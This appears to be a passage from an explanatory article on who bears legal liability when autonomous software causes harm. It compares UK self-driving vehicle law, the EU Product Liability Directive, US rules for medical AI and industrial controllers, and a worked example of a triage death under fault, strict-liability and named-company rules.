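Under a fault rule, the injured person has to prove that someone was careless. Strict product liability removes that requirement, but the person still has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury. Florida courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Proving that a neural network had a reasonable alternative design could require expensive experts and access to the company's data.

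A law can avoid much of this by making a company responsible in advance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does so for cars that can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring them. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must still take over after a valid request from the car. If the vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false safety information.

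Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The car's insurer pays the victim first, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to sue a software company. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The immunity for users would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both cars needed a person to watch the road. But it could make carmakers more careful about calling a car self-driving, since they would be accepting responsibility for how it drives. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

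The EU has instead strengthened product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026, to products that reach the market after that date. It makes several changes that matter for autonomous systems:

- Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a car or through the internet. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after sale, for example through an update or a failure to supply a needed security update.
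- If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- A court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

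The company can rebut each presumption. The disclosure rule could still have changed the dispute over Tesla's data, because a claimant in the EU wouldn't have to show that a company withheld evidence in bad faith. Companies can also generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though countries may limit this defence. A maker of learning software might try to use this defence for behaviour nobody expected, which would bring back part of the responsibility gap.

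The directive doesn't help someone who wants to sue a hospital for using good software carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims therefore remain under each country's own law.

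### Clinicians, hospitals and software makers

When software advises a clinician, courts ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A doctor can be negligent for following obviously bad advice or for ignoring good advice. The hospital generally answers for its employees' negligence and for its own decisions about which software to buy, how to test it and where to set the alert threshold.

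Suing the software's maker is harder in the United States, partly because some courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that went through full premarket approval, though usually not over those cleared through the easier 510(k) route. A maker can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Contracts may also cap the maker's liability or make the hospital cover the maker's losses. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised hospitals in 2024 to negotiate these terms when they buy AI.

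Much of this changes when the software acts alone. The clinician makes no judgement about the case that could be careless, although they may use the software on the wrong kind of patient or fail to act on its result. The maker also can't rely on a doctor to pass on its warnings. Since 2019 the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry suitable insurance.

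Digital Diagnostics, the company behind IDx-DR, has accepted liability for its eye-disease screening system. It probably won't have to pay for every missed case, though. If a clinic screens 10,000 people and 1,000 have the disease, a system that detects 87.2% of cases will miss 128 people even when it performs exactly as its trial predicted. A court might well decide that misses within the published error rate show neither negligence nor a defect.

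Utah began testing a broader kind of autonomy in January 2026. Under an agreement that relaxes some state rules, software from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 routine drugs without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software handles that class alone. The software refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that covers the software's decisions.

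Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be compensated, at least up to the policy's limit. It doesn't settle whether a court should compare the software with a careful doctor or with a better-designed product. The two tests could give different results if the software made an error that few doctors would make but that no available design could avoid.

### Plant operators

The company that runs an industrial plant usually keeps its safety duties even when a supplier's software operates the valves. In the United States, injured workers generally receive compensation from their employer's insurance without proving fault, but in return they usually can't sue the employer. They may still be able to sue the maker of a defective controller.

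The EU directive covers injuries to people but not damage to property used only for business. If a learned controller ruins a distillation column, the contract between the plant and its supplier will largely determine who pays.

Companies can also be convicted of crimes. BP's refining subsidiary pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, and paid a $50 million fine. Prosecutors didn't need to find one operator to blame. The same approach might suit a case where plant managers had ignored repeated warnings about a controller.

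### One death under three rules

Suppose a man with asthma uses a hospital's online triage service. The software tells him to see a doctor within two days, no clinician reviews its advice, and he dies that night. Prompt treatment would have given him an 80% chance of survival instead of almost none, and his family's loss is $3 million.

In one version, the maker and the hospital tested the software carefully, but it still underrates asthma attacks that build slowly. In the other, the software would have sent him to the emergency department if the hospital had not raised the alert threshold against the maker's instructions. The third rule in the table draws on the UK's approach to cars and makes the maker pay first whenever the software acts alone.

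| Rule | Everyone was careful | Hospital changed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Nobody pays | Hospital pays |
| Strict product liability | Maker pays if the family proves a defect | Maker probably doesn't pay |
| Named company | Maker pays | Maker pays, then recovers the money from the hospital |

Under the fault rule, the family gets nothing in the first version, even though the software gave dangerous advice. Strict liability helps the family there, but in the second version it could lose if it sued only the maker. Under the EU directive, a hospital that substantially modifies a product can itself become liable as a manufacturer. Under the named-company rule, the family receives compensation in both versions, and the two organisations are left to argue about who bears the cost. But the maker has to insure against hospitals' mistakes, which would raise the price of the software.

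Under all of the rules, the family must still show that the advice caused the death. If prompt treatment would have given the man only a 33% chance of survival, the family would lose in any court that requires causation to be more likely than not. Some US states compensate for the lost chance instead, which would give the family about a third of its loss, or $1 million.
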